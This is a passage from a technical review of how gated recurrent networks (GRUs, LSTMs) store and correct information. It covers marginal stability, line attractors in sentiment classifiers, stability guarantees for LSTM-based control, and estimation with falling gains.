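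Slow modes can hold a memory only if the units with open gates are stable. In the same limit, the other eigenvalues fill a disc centered on −1, and the disc widens as $g$ increases. While its radius is below 1, disturbances outside the slow modes die away and the system is marginally stable. If the radius exceeds 1, the network is chaotic, so tiny differences grow and the state never settles.

With graded gates, the network's resting state becomes unstable at $g = 2$ and chaos follows. With perfectly switch-like gates, the network is marginally stable for $2 < g \le 6.2$. The comparable ungated network is marginally stable at only one value of $g$.

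Krishnamurthy and colleagues demonstrated the memory in a simulation with $\alpha = 30$ and $g = 3$. They applied an input along a slow mode for 10 time units. This shifted the state by an amount that depended on the input's strength, and the shift lasted long after the input ended, although each unit's own time constant was 1. The effect of an input in a different direction soon decayed. The state is still unstable at any finite $\alpha$, so the network eventually loses the memory, but the largest eigenvalue approaches 0 exponentially fast as $\alpha$ increases.

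The gates can also erase what the network has stored. If the output gates close briefly, the units stop driving one another and the state decays to zero. Opening more of the update gates can push the network out of the marginally stable range. In another simulation with somewhat more sensitive output gates, a positive input to the update gates for 20 time units caused chaotic activity and scrambled the stored state.

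An earlier paper, *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020), found that gates have the same separate roles in the standard discrete-time designs. The GRU's update gate and the LSTM's forget gate create slow modes, which in discrete time have eigenvalues near 1. The GRU's reset gate and the LSTM's input and output gates mainly determine the size of the largest eigenvalue.

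These calculations assume that the network's state is statistically independent of its weights. That assumption works well for large random networks, but training adjusts the weights according to the states the network visits. The derived properties will therefore change during training, as Can and colleagues acknowledge. A trained network's gates also don't have to be switch-like. So the theory shows that a gated network can easily start out close to marginal stability, but not that training keeps it there.

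### Frozen stabilisation

In the marginally stable networks, about half the units have open gates and could move, yet the whole network comes to rest. Can and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Emergence of memory manifolds*, call the mechanism frozen stabilisation and explain it with a simpler network that has no output gate:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \sigma(Wh) \odot \big[-h + J\tanh(gh)\big]$$

The matrices $W$ and $J$ are random, and the gates are perfect switches. At any moment about half the entries of $Wh$ are negative. Those units have a gate of 0 and are frozen, while the others have a gate of 1 and are active. Splitting the state into frozen units $h^f$ and active units $h^a$ gives

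$$\frac{dh^f}{dt} = 0, \qquad \frac{dh^a}{dt} = -h^a + J^a\tanh(g h^a) + \beta, \qquad \beta = J^f\tanh(g h^f)$$

where $J^a$ and $J^f$ contain the weights that reach the active units from other active units and from frozen ones. Since the frozen units don't move, $\beta$ is constant. The active units therefore behave like an ungated network with a constant random input.

Without that input, such a network would be chaotic for $g > 1$. A strong enough constant input suppresses the chaos and brings the network to a fixed point. Can and Krishnamurthy calculated how strong the input has to be and how strong the frozen units typically make it, and found that it is strong enough for $1 < g \lesssim 3.27$. (These limits are roughly half the earlier ones because this network has no output gate to halve the signals.) Once the active units settle, the gates stop changing too. At higher $g$, half the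 gates are still closed at any moment, but the active units keep fluctuating and so keep changing which units are frozen.

If a small disturbance moves one frozen unit, it stays where it was moved because its gate is closed. The value of $\beta$ shifts slightly, and the active units settle at slightly different values, so the network reaches another fixed point right next to the old one. The fixed points therefore form a continuous surface, with as many dimensions as there are frozen units. For a network of three units, Can and Krishnamurthy plotted this surface and found two connected two-dimensional sheets, each with a different pair of frozen units.

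Changing the frozen values moves the point where the active units come to rest, somewhat as turning a dial resets a thermostat. But the active units reach that point through the same leaky dynamics as any ungated unit. The network stores its memory in the frozen values, and it doesn't correct disturbances to them.

Small independent changes to all the weights in $J$ act like a slight increase in $g$, so the surface survives them unless $g$ is close to its limit. But a coordinated change that strengthens a single pattern across the whole matrix can destroy the surface. A gradient update is a sum of such patterns, one for each time step, so the surface may not survive training even if it survives random changes.

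In practice, trained networks seem to only approximate a continuous attractor. Ságodi and colleagues trained ungated networks, LSTMs and GRUs on tasks that required remembering an angle. Every solution contained a slow surface with the shape the task required, most often a ring on which stable fixed points alternated with saddles. Networks that performed equally well over the 256 time steps used in training could perform very differently over longer periods, depending on how many fixed points they had. The ungated networks also found such solutions, so gates are not necessary for a good approximate memory.

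### What one or two GRU units can do

Large random networks show typical behavior, whereas very small ones allow a more complete survey. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, studied GRUs without input in the continuous-time form

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = z \odot (\tilde h - h)$$

A state is a fixed point when it equals the candidate state computed from it, whatever the value of the update gate. Jordan and colleagues therefore treat the gate as affecting only speed. This is exactly true for one unit. With two units, different gate values don't move the fixed points, but they can make a stable one unstable. The two-unit survey holds both update gates at one half, so this problem doesn't arise there.

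Jordan and colleagues proved that a single unit has one, two or three fixed points. With one, the state always decays to the same value. With three, two are stable, and the unstable one between them separates the starting states that lead to each, so the unit can store one bit. Two fixed points is the borderline case, where a small change in the weights either removes one of them or splits it into a stable and an unstable one. Such a change in the number or type of fixed points is called a bifurcation. Just before a new pair appears, the state already slows down where the pair will form, which can serve as a temporary memory. A single unit in continuous time can't oscillate, because it would have to pass through the same value in both directions.

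Jordan and colleagues found 36 different arrangements of multiple fixed points in networks with two units. The largest has 11 fixed points, of which five are stable, five are saddles and one repels states in every direction. Two units can therefore store one of at least five discrete values. They found the arrangements by hand, so there may be others.

Two units can also oscillate. In one example the recurrent weights, after the reset gate has halved them, rotate the state by an angle $\theta$ and multiply its length by 1.5. Near zero, disturbances grow at a rate proportional to $1.5\cos\theta - 1$. At 60 degrees the rate is negative and the state spirals in to zero. Below about 48 degrees it is positive, and the state spirals outward until tanh limits its growth and it settles onto a limit cycle, a closed path to which nearby states return. The change from a stable point to a limit cycle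 is called a Hopf bifurcation. For other weights, the survey also found homoclinic orbits, which leave a fixed point and eventually return to it.

Jordan and colleagues found no continuous attractor in two-unit GRUs. The closest they found was a short stretch along which the state moves very slowly. When trained to predict 29 steps of various systems, these GRUs learned a limit cycle and imitated a line attractor over a limited range. They failed to learn a ring attractor and formed a handful of separate fixed points instead. GRUs with up to 16 units came closer to a ring. No line attractor in a GRU can extend forever, because the units' values are bounded.

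Networks trained on the same task can also develop different kinds of memory. Jordan and colleagues trained two-unit GRUs to classify ten-element sequences by their first three elements; the other seven were noise. When the noise had a variance of 1, the trained network had two stable fixed points, one for each class, and this should also work for longer sequences. When the variance was 2.5, the network relied on a limit cycle. Its output depended on where in the cycle the sequence ended, so it would make mistakes on longer sequences.

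### What control engineers want from an LSTM

Engineers who use an LSTM in a control system often want a guarantee that it will forget its starting state. *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues, 2019) uses an LSTM as a model of the plant. In model predictive control, an optimizer uses such a model to choose a sequence of future actions, applies only the first, and repeats the calculation at the next step. The calculation requires the LSTM's current state, which no sensor in the plant measures, so the control system has to start from a guess and converge on the right value.

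A network is input-to-state stable if the influence of its starting state dies away and bounded inputs can't make its state grow without limit. The incremental version compares two copies of the network. If they start in different states and receive the same inputs, their states must converge. If their inputs differ, the lasting difference between their states must stay within a bound set by how much their inputs differ.

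Terzi and colleagues proved that an LSTM is input-to-state stable if

$$\bar f + \bar o\,\bar i\,\|U_c\| < 1$$

The bars denote upper bounds on the forget, output and input gates over all permitted inputs and hidden states. To get $\bar f$, for example, one scales the input weights by the largest permitted input, sums the absolute values of the weights and bias for each forget gate, and applies the sigmoid to the largest sum. The norm $\|U_c\|$ is the largest factor by which the recurrent weights into the candidate can stretch a vector.

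Old cell content reaches the next cell state by two routes, and the inequality adds the bounds on both. The direct route multiplies the content by at most $\bar f$. The indirect route runs through the output gate, the candidate's recurrent weights and then the input gate, and multiplies it by at most $\bar o\,\bar i\,\|U_c\|$. If the sum is below 1, old content must shrink.

Can and colleagues give a condition of the same form for a random LSTM to be stable near zero. They use the gates' actual values at zero and the typical strength of the random weights, so their condition covers only small disturbances around that point. Terzi and colleagues use worst-case values, so their guarantee covers every permitted input.

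The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a trained LSTM that fails it may still be stable. It can also be very conservative. Suppose every forget gate has a bias of −5 and zero weights, so its value is always 0.007. Because the bound uses absolute values, it gives $\bar f = 0.993$. If the input and output gates are always one half and $\|U_c\| = 1$, the left side is 1.24 and the condition fails, although at most 26% of the old content survives each step.

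For the incremental version, the largest eigenvalue of this matrix must be below 1 in size:

$$A_\delta = \begin{bmatrix} \bar f & a \\ \bar o \bar f & \bar o a + \tfrac14 \tanh(\bar c)\,\|U_o\| \end{bmatrix}, \qquad a = \tfrac14\|U_f\|\,\bar c + \bar i\,\|U_c\| + \tfrac14\|U_i\|\,\bar q$$

Here $\bar q$ is the largest possible candidate, $\bar c = \bar i \bar q/(1-\bar f)$ is the largest possible cell value, and ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. The matrix bounds how far apart the cell states and hidden states of the two copies can be after one more step. The three terms in $a$ are worst-case versions of the extra terms in the LSTM's derivative, which come from the forget gate, the candidate and the input gate, in that order. The last term in the matrix accounts for the output gate.

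Terzi and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for violating this condition. They trained an LSTM with seven cells on a simulated chemical reactor, with one step every 10 seconds. The trained network had $\bar f = 0.82$ and a largest eigenvalue of 0.95. The direct route alone would have a time constant of at most five steps. The guaranteed bound for all routes together has a time constant of about 20 steps, or 200 seconds, and less than 1% of any difference between two starting states remains after 100 steps.

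A second copy of the LSTM, used as an observer, estimates the original's state. Its gates receive the difference between the measured and predicted acidity, an explicit error term that was added because a standard LSTM has none. The copy would converge without this correction, since the effect of the original network's starting state fades over time, but the correction is meant to make convergence faster and more reliable. In simulation, the controller followed a series of target values for the acidity. Near pH 8, the estimated output kept a constant offset because the LSTM didn't match the reactor exactly.

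### Guaranteed forgetting against lasting memory

A network with the incremental guarantee can't hold a value indefinitely. Suppose one copy has stored 0.3 and another 0.8, and both then receive the same inputs. The guarantee requires their states to converge, so eventually no output layer could recover which number either copy had stored. The same argument rules out storing a single bit in two attractors. Plain input-to-state stability is weaker, since it forces the state to zero when the inputs and the candidate's biases are zero, but only limits the state's size if the biases are not zero.

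The guarantee allows a long but finite memory only if the recurrent weights are small. For the direct route to have a time constant of 100 steps, $\bar f$ must be at least 0.99. Because the bounds use absolute values, $\bar i$ and $\bar o$ are at least one half, so Terzi and colleagues' first condition requires $\|U_c\| < 0.04$. The cells could then barely influence one another's candidates, and the LSTM would be nearly a set of separate leaky accumulators.

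A network can combine memory and stability by remembering in some directions of its state space and being stable in others, as on a line attractor. It can also do the two at different times, as when gates hold a value until a particular input erases it. The stability guarantee for the LSTM rules out both arrangements, because it requires the network to forget in every direction and for every permitted input.

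This matters for integral action. Suppose an LSTM with the incremental guarantee controls a heater and receives only the temperature error as input. If the error stays at zero, the network converges to a single state, and therefore a single level of heating, whatever happened before. But a room needs more heat on a cold day than on a mild one to stay at the same temperature, so the network must leave a lasting temperature error on at least one of those days.

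*Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Schimperna and Magni, 2023) solves the corresponding problem in predictive control by placing the lasting memory outside the LSTM. The method keeps the incremental guarantee for the LSTM and adds a separate state that represents a constant disturbance. An observer estimates this disturbance from the measured output, and the controller uses the estimate to adjust its targets. The offset disappears if the closed loop settles and the reference and disturbance become constant.

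## How does a trained network accumulate evidence from text?

In sentiment classification, a network reads a review one word at a time and then predicts whether the review is positive or negative. The network's output can't change the next word, so the network controls nothing outside itself. It could still correct a running estimate, or return its state to a stable set after a disturbance.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs, GRUs, ungated networks and update-gate networks (which have only one gate) on this task. They used 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They then analyzed the best network of each kind with the method Sussillo and Barak had applied to the three-bit memory.

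### How to find fixed points and read them

The method starts with a search for the network's fixed points in the absence of input. For any state $h$ with $N$ entries, one calculates

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

$q$ is the average squared change per entry over one step, so it is zero at a fixed point. In an LSTM, $h$ has to include the cell state as well as the hidden state, because both must stay constant at a fixed point. An optimizer starts from a state that the network visited while reading real reviews and adjusts that state, with the weights fixed, until $q$ stops falling. Repeating this from many visited states maps the fixed points near which the network operates.

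Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted a point if $q$ was below $10^{-8}$, meaning a typical entry changes by less than 0.0001 per step. They found about 500 such points for each architecture. Zero input is a reasonable stand-in for an uninformative word because the average word vector was almost exactly zero.

Near a fixed point $h^*$, the update is approximately linear:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

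where $\Delta h$ is the displacement from $h^*$. The matrix $J^{\text{rec}}$ is the Jacobian discussed earlier, and $J^{\text{inp}}$ describes how the input moves the state. In a linear system the effects of different words simply add up, so we can follow one word on its own. After $k$ more steps, its effect on the state is

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,\big(\ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}} x\big)$$

Here $J^{\text{inp}}x$ is the immediate change that the word makes to the state. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ belongs to one mode of the network, and the left eigenvector $\ell_a$ measures how much of the change enters that mode. The factor $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction that remains after $k$ steps, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the remaining part shifts the state. A decaying mode has a time constant of $-1/\ln|\lambda_a|$, the same formula as for a forget gate. In a review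 of 175 words, a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.999 keeps 84% of the first word's contribution until the end, while one with 0.99 keeps 17%.

### A line attractor that adds up sentiment

In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the fixed points lay along a curve aligned with the output weights, so each position on the curve corresponded to a prediction between very negative and very positive. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network from a randomly chosen state that it had visited and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of around 100, and the others decayed faster. Yelp reviews average about 175 words, so only a few modes can carry information from the beginning of a review to its end.

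Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards the positive end of the curve, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the negative end, and neutral words hardly moved it. The left eigenvector of the slowest mode distinguished these kinds of words, and its right eigenvector pointed along the curve. The network therefore approximates a line attractor, and the state's position along it is a running total of sentiment. The same arrangement appeared in nearly every combination of architecture and dataset, including ungated networks, although gates make slow directions easier to obtain. Unusually, the state of the ungated network trained on Yelp oscillated.

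A bag-of-words model gives a sense of how much a running total can explain. It assigns each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, ignoring the order of the words, as an ideal line attractor would. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report these test accuracies:

| | Bag of words | Ungated | Update-gate | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
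| Stanford Sentiment | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

On IMDB the bag-of-words model beat all four networks, and on Yelp it came within 2.5 percentage points of the best one. Adding up words therefore accounts for most of the accuracy, but the gated networks did more than that on Yelp.

The linear approximation only partly reproduces the LSTM's behavior. Starting from the LSTM's true state and linearizing around the nearest fixed point, it predicted the next state with an error of about 10% of the state's size. Many words barely change the state, so this error could be larger than a word's effect. The errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearized network classified reviews much worse than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the linearized network probably did poorly because of approximation errors, not because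 the task requires a nonlinear network.

This mechanism doesn't compare the running total with anything. "Awful" pushes the state toward negative whether the review so far has been glowing or scathing, whereas a proportional controller's push would depend on the gap between the total and some other value. Adding up evidence can still be a good way to estimate something. A disturbance that moves the state off the line dies away, but one along the line stays in the total because it is indistinguishable from evidence.

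### How "not" changes the next few words

Shuffling the words of a review would not change how a pure accumulator classifies it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffled the words in the Yelp test reviews, and the accuracy of their best GRU fell by about 4%, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model. The other gated networks lost a similar amount, but shuffling made no real difference to the ungated network's accuracy.

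Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first invented a small language to see what the gated networks gained from word order. Five of its words, "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome", have the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. An intensifier, like "extremely", doubles the value of the next word, and a negator, like "not", flips the sign of the next four. They trained networks on random sequences of 50 words to output the running total at every step. "Good" should add 1, "extremely good" should add 2, and "not the the good" should subtract 1.

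A GRU trained on this language kept the running total on a line attractor. The modifier "extremely" pushed its state off the line for one step, and "not" pushed it off for four. Near the line, the linearized GRU had a mode with an eigenvalue close to 1, which held the total. It also had a mode that decayed very quickly and responded to "extremely", and an oscillating pair that responded to "not". When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the state that fed the fast mode, "extremely" no longer affected a following "bad". Removing the part that fed the oscillating pair eliminated the effect of "not", even with filler words between "not" and "bad".

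A displacement off the line matters because the effect of a word depends on the state in which it arrives. In a GRU, for example, the old state helps to set the gates. In the GRU trained on Yelp, the matrix $J^{\text{inp}}$ after a modifier was close to

$$J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) \approx J^{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big[(h^{\text{mod}} - h^*)^\top m^p\big]\,A^p$$

where $h^*$ is a point on the line and $h^{\text{mod}}$ is the state just after the modifier. The bracket measures how far the modifier has pushed the state in the direction $m^p$, and the fixed matrix $A^p$ describes how a push in that direction changes the effect of every word in the vocabulary. With three such terms, the formula captured 98% of the variation in $J^{\text{inp}}$ across modifiers. As the state returns to the line, the bracket shrinks and words regain their usual effect.

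Real reviews don't come with labelled modifiers, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched the 10,000 most common words for ones that substantially changed $J^{\text{inp}}$. They found "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious ones such as "two" and "poisoning". After a modifier, the state returned to the line over 5 to 10 steps. Two directions accounted for 96% of the variation in where modifiers sent the state, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Negators pushed the state to one side and intensifiers to another. "Zero" and "five", which matter mostly when "stars" comes next, moved the state only along the faster-decaying direction.

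Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then tested whether the Yelp GRU needed these directions by removing them from its state at every step, along with a third direction that made a small contribution. The GRU still added up positive and negative words, but "not" and "extremely" lost their effect, and accuracy fell about as much as it had when they shuffled the words. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect.

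A bag-of-words model with similar additions recovered about 90% of the GRU's advantage on Yelp. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 400 modifier words whose influence decays exponentially, three extra sets of word weights that the modifiers switch on, and special treatment of the beginning and end of a review. These additions raised the model's accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, compared with 95.84% for the GRU. The model has no error signal, so it achieves nearly all of the GRU's advantage without one.

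### Correcting the past or reweighting the future

The modifiers adjust a gain, in control terms: they change how much the next few words count, and in which direction. Suppose a review in the toy language reads "good, not, good". The first "good" raises the total to 1, "not" reverses the sign of what follows, and the second "good" brings the total back to 0. The first "good" still counts as +1. To correct past evidence, the network would have to change the total by an amount that depended on what it had already added.

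In the toy language this follows from the rules of the task. The evidence for the Yelp GRU is incomplete because Maheswaranathan and Sussillo defined the modifier directions as perpendicular to the line attractor, so those directions can't be used to tell whether "not" also shifts the total. They also measured the changes in $J^{\text{inp}}$ from only one point on the line. One could test whether "not" ever corrects past evidence by setting the total to several values before presenting "not", then checking whether "not" lowers high totals and raises low ones.

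The Yelp GRU revises a word's contribution after reading it, but only in a limited sense. A positive or negative word at first moves the prediction further than it eventually will, and the excess fades over about 50 steps, so the last words of a review count for more. The fading comes mainly from two decaying modes, with time constants of about 7 and 20 words, and does not depend on whether later words contradict the earlier one. The extra weight on the last words improves accuracy only slightly. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 blank steps to the end of each review so that the excess could fade, the GRU got 20 more test reviews wrong, or 0.05%.

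Earlier work on arithmetic also found a total combined with a mode that affects how later inputs are counted. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, trained GRUs and ungated networks with 15 units to evaluate expressions such as (10 − (5 + 3)), one symbol at a time. A network could work out the inner bracket first and store the 10 for later. It could also keep a running total and remember whether to add or subtract the next number, which gives 10, then 5, then 2. Hupkes and colleagues trained classifiers to read from the hidden state the quantities each strategy requires, and the results favored the running total. These classifiers don't show how the network uses the total.

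### Cells that count and remember

Earlier studies mostly looked for individual units with an obvious meaning. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or the Linux source code. One cell tracked line length by starting each line at a high value and decaying until the line ended. Others were active inside quotation marks or brackets. Training passed error signals back through only 100 characters, but a quotation cell stayed on for about 230.

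Karpathy and colleagues also found forget gates that were above 0.9 almost all the time, and described the cells with these gates as nearly perfect integrators. The threshold is too low to establish that, because a cell with a gate of 0.9 loses most of its content within 10 steps. The quotation cell is better evidence of long memory, since it visibly held its value.

Counting gives a more precise test because the right answer is exact. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) trained small LSTMs and GRUs to recognize strings in which a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's. The LSTM learned to count up in its cell state on each a and down on each b. Trained on runs of up to 100 letters, it worked on runs of up to 256. GRU units are bounded, which limits their ability to count. The trained GRU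 had no clear counter and made mistakes from 39 letters onward, well within its training range.

The LSTM failed on longer runs because its gates were not quite fully open. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that adds 0.99 for each a but subtracts only 0.98 for each b. After 100 of each, the cell holds 1 instead of 0, an error about as large as the count for one letter. Over a range of run lengths beyond 256, the LSTM rejected strings with equal runs of a's and b's and accepted strings with one extra b. Its counter receives no signal that it has drifted. An integral controller also accumulates, but it accumulates an error that its own actions reduce, so a small inaccuracy in its accumulator need not build up.

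### Protecting a memory and repairing it

In English, a verb must agree with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "the boy near the cars greets". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an LSTM trained to predict words in Wikipedia handles such sentences. They silenced each of its 1,300 units in turn. Silencing most units did not consistently reduce accuracy to around chance on the harder sentences, where the two nouns differ in number, but silencing either of two units did. Silencing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 92% to 48% for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. Silencing unit 988 reduced it from 87% to 54% for singular subjects followed by a plural noun.

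In these two number units, the input gate opens at the subject and then closes, while the forget gate stays near 1 until the verb, so a noun in between can't overwrite the stored number. A third unit, 1150, is active from the subject until the verb. It has exceptionally strong weights to the number units' gates, positive for the forget gates and negative for the input gates. Lakretz and colleagues infer, mainly from these weights and the unit's activity, that it acts as a signal to remember and then to update. Silencing unit 1150 alone did not have the drastic effect of silencing a number unit, but silencing a group of syntax-related units did reduce accuracy on sentences with a noun between the subject and verb.

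This circuit keeps interference out, but it doesn't detect or undo interference that gets in. Ten other units track whether the most recent noun is singular or plural. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that when the LSTM chose the wrong verb, the two long-range units usually still held the right number, so the short-range units may have outweighed them. In those cases, the network held the information needed to detect the mistake but did not use it to correct the output.

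In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) corrected such mistakes by adjusting the network's states from outside. They trained linear classifiers to read the verb's number (singular or plural) from the hidden and cell states of the same language model. When the model went on to choose the wrong verb, the stored number was already less reliable at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. So they paused the LSTM right after the subject, compared the classifiers' predictions with the correct number, and moved both states a small step in the direction that reduced the difference. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

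Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the test set's 41 ordinary sentences (3 more correct answers) and from 70.7% to 75.6% on its 369 nonsense sentences with the same grammar (18 more). The classifiers also predicted grammatical number more accurately at later steps and from the gates, which Giulianelli and colleagues had not directly changed.

Giulianelli and colleagues supplied all three parts of the error-correcting loop in this procedure: a reference (the correct answer), a measurement (the classifier's reading) and an adjustment that reduces the difference between them. The experiment is good evidence that the LSTM uses the stored number, because changing that number changed the verb in the predicted direction. It also suggests that the LSTM had no reliable equivalent loop of its own, since otherwise there would have been less to repair.

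### What fixed points can miss

The fixed-point method leaves open which fixed point to use for a given state, and its errors accumulate when it predicts many steps ahead. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* describes a way to avoid both problems by training a linear approximation together with the network. An auxiliary network looks at the current state $a_{t-1}$ of the approximation and proposes a point $e_t$. The approximation then takes one step using the main network's Jacobians at that point:

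$$a_t - e_t = J^{\text{rec}}(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J^{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,x_t$$

The formula applies when the analysis linearizes around zero input. The training loss rewards both the network and the approximation for performing the task, and penalizes points $e_t$ that are not fixed points and differences between the two systems' states. After training, the approximation can run through a whole sequence without correction from the true state and still match the network much better than the standard method does when predicting only one step ahead.

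However, the extra loss terms can change the network under study. On a version of the three-bit memory task, a GRU trained with these terms developed eight marginally stable fixed points, an arrangement that differed from an ordinary GRU's. The fixed points of an ordinary GRU that had already learned the task changed to this arrangement when training continued with the extra terms. The solution stayed much the same in an ungated network trained to add up one of two inputs and ignore the other. The method therefore can't be relied on to explain how an existing network works unless someone checks that the solution hasn't changed.

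Analyzing a network without input can also miss the mechanism entirely. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained ungated networks to imitate a process that jumps at random between hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The networks received random noise as input at every step. Without input, each trained network always settled at a single fixed point rather than having one attractor for each hidden state.

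With noise, the network's state circulated around a closed orbit, moving slowly through regions that corresponded to different outputs and quickly between them. In a network that imitated a two-state process, about 70 units accumulated the noise until it activated one of two groups of three "kick neurons", which pushed the state into the other region. Torre and colleagues confirmed this by intervening. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the state in its current region, doubling their activity made it overshoot, and changing the noise that reached them through the accumulating units had matching effects. The recurrent connections pull the state back when noise pushes it outward, so the orbit is stable. But switching depends on the noise, so the network doesn't cancel it as a regulator would.

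For some tasks, a list of discrete states is more informative than a set of linear modes. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained an ungated network of 100 units to report whether it had seen an odd or even number of ones. They drew each hidden state the network reached as a node in a diagram and recorded which state each new symbol led to. Early in training, almost every input sequence led to its own state, so the network had in effect memorized the sequences. Later, states began to merge, and once the number of distinct states became finite, the network suddenly worked for sequences of any length. It was still correct on sequences of 10,000 symbols after training on sequences of up to 10.

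All 103,460 pairs of states that merged required the same outputs for every possible continuation, so merging lost nothing the task needed. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to the network's continuity. If two nearby states require the same output and one already produces it, moving the other closer is often the quickest way to reduce the loss. Many redundant states remained, and when they merged these with a standard algorithm, they got the two-state diagram one would draw for the task. Different networks can therefore implement the same algorithm with different sets of states.

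The parity network was reliable, while the LSTM that counted letters gradually drifted. For two different histories to end in the same state, the update has to erase the difference between them, and it may erase small errors too. A counter can't erase small differences between its states, because they may be part of the count.

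## Does the hidden state behave like an estimate that new evidence corrects?

The sentiment networks added up evidence without comparing it with anything. Estimating a hidden quantity is harder, because how far a new reading should move the estimate depends on how much evidence came before it.

### Why the gain has to fall

Suppose a room stays at one temperature, and a thermometer gives a noisy reading of it at every step. Without any other information, the best estimate after $n$ readings is their average. An estimator doesn't have to store all the readings to calculate it, because the average $m_n$ satisfies

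$$m_n = m_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,(x_n - m_{n-1})$$

where $x_n$ is the newest reading. This is the Kalman filter's correction with a gain of $1/n$. If the noise in each reading has variance $\sigma^2$, the average has variance $\sigma^2/n$.

Now give the job to a single GRU unit whose candidate equals the reading and whose update gate is fixed at 0.2. At each step, the old estimate gets a weight of 0.8 and the reading a weight of 0.2. Variances scale with the squares of the weights, so the variance $V$ of the estimate settles where

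$$V = 0.8^2\,V + 0.2^2\,\sigma^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V = \frac{0.2}{1.8}\,\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{9}$$

That is as good as averaging nine readings, and more readings never improve it. The table gives the variances as fractions of $\sigma^2$, with both estimators starting from the first reading.

| Readings | Optimal gain | Variance with the optimal gain | Variance with a gate of 0.2 |
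|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.127 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.111 |

A fixed gate is sometimes the right choice. If the temperature drifts randomly, old readings go out of date and the optimal gain levels off above zero. A gate of 0.2 is exactly optimal in the long run if the temperature takes a random step between readings and the variance of these steps is one twentieth of the noise variance.

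For a constant temperature, though, the network has to vary its gain with its history. A GRU's update gate would have to equal $1/n$ at reading $n$, so the input to its sigmoid would have to be $-\ln(n-1)$, which is 0 at the second reading, −2.2 at the tenth and −2.9 at the twentieth. The gate receives the previous hidden state, so a second unit could rise slowly over time and lower the gate's value through a negative weight. GRU units are bounded, so this unit would eventually stop rising. If the gate then stays at 0.05, the estimate's variance levels off at 1/39 of the noise variance.

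An LSTM could instead add up the readings in one cell and count them in another, and later layers could divide the sum by the count. The estimates would be the same, and each reading would still move the estimate by $1/n$ of the gap between the reading and the previous estimate, although nothing in the network would calculate that gap.

An experimenter could distinguish the two mechanisms by changing the stored count, for example from 4 to 8 after four readings that average 20 degrees. If the network stores a sum, its estimate immediately drops to 10. If it stores the average, its estimate stays at 20, but the next reading gets a weight of 1/9 instead of 1/5.

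### A state machine for coin tosses

Researchers draw a new hidden quantity at the start of every training sequence so that the network learns to estimate it rather than memorize one answer. This is a form of meta-learning, in which the network learns how to adapt to each new case. Its weights stay fixed after training, so any adaptation within a sequence has to happen in its state.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this training should produce something close to Bayesian estimation, even though Bayes' rule isn't programmed into the network. The network never receives the hidden quantity, and its loss depends only on how well it predicts the next observation. The predictor with the lowest expected loss averages the predictions for every possible value of the hidden quantity, weighted by each value's probability given the observations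 so far. A network with close to the lowest loss must therefore make nearly the same predictions.

Their example is a coin with an unknown bias, where all biases are equally likely at first. After $h$ heads in $t$ tosses, the best estimate of the probability of heads is $(h+1)/(t+2)$. An optimal predictor therefore needs to store only $h$ and $t$. After ten tosses there are 11 possible pairs of counts, but 1,024 possible sequences.

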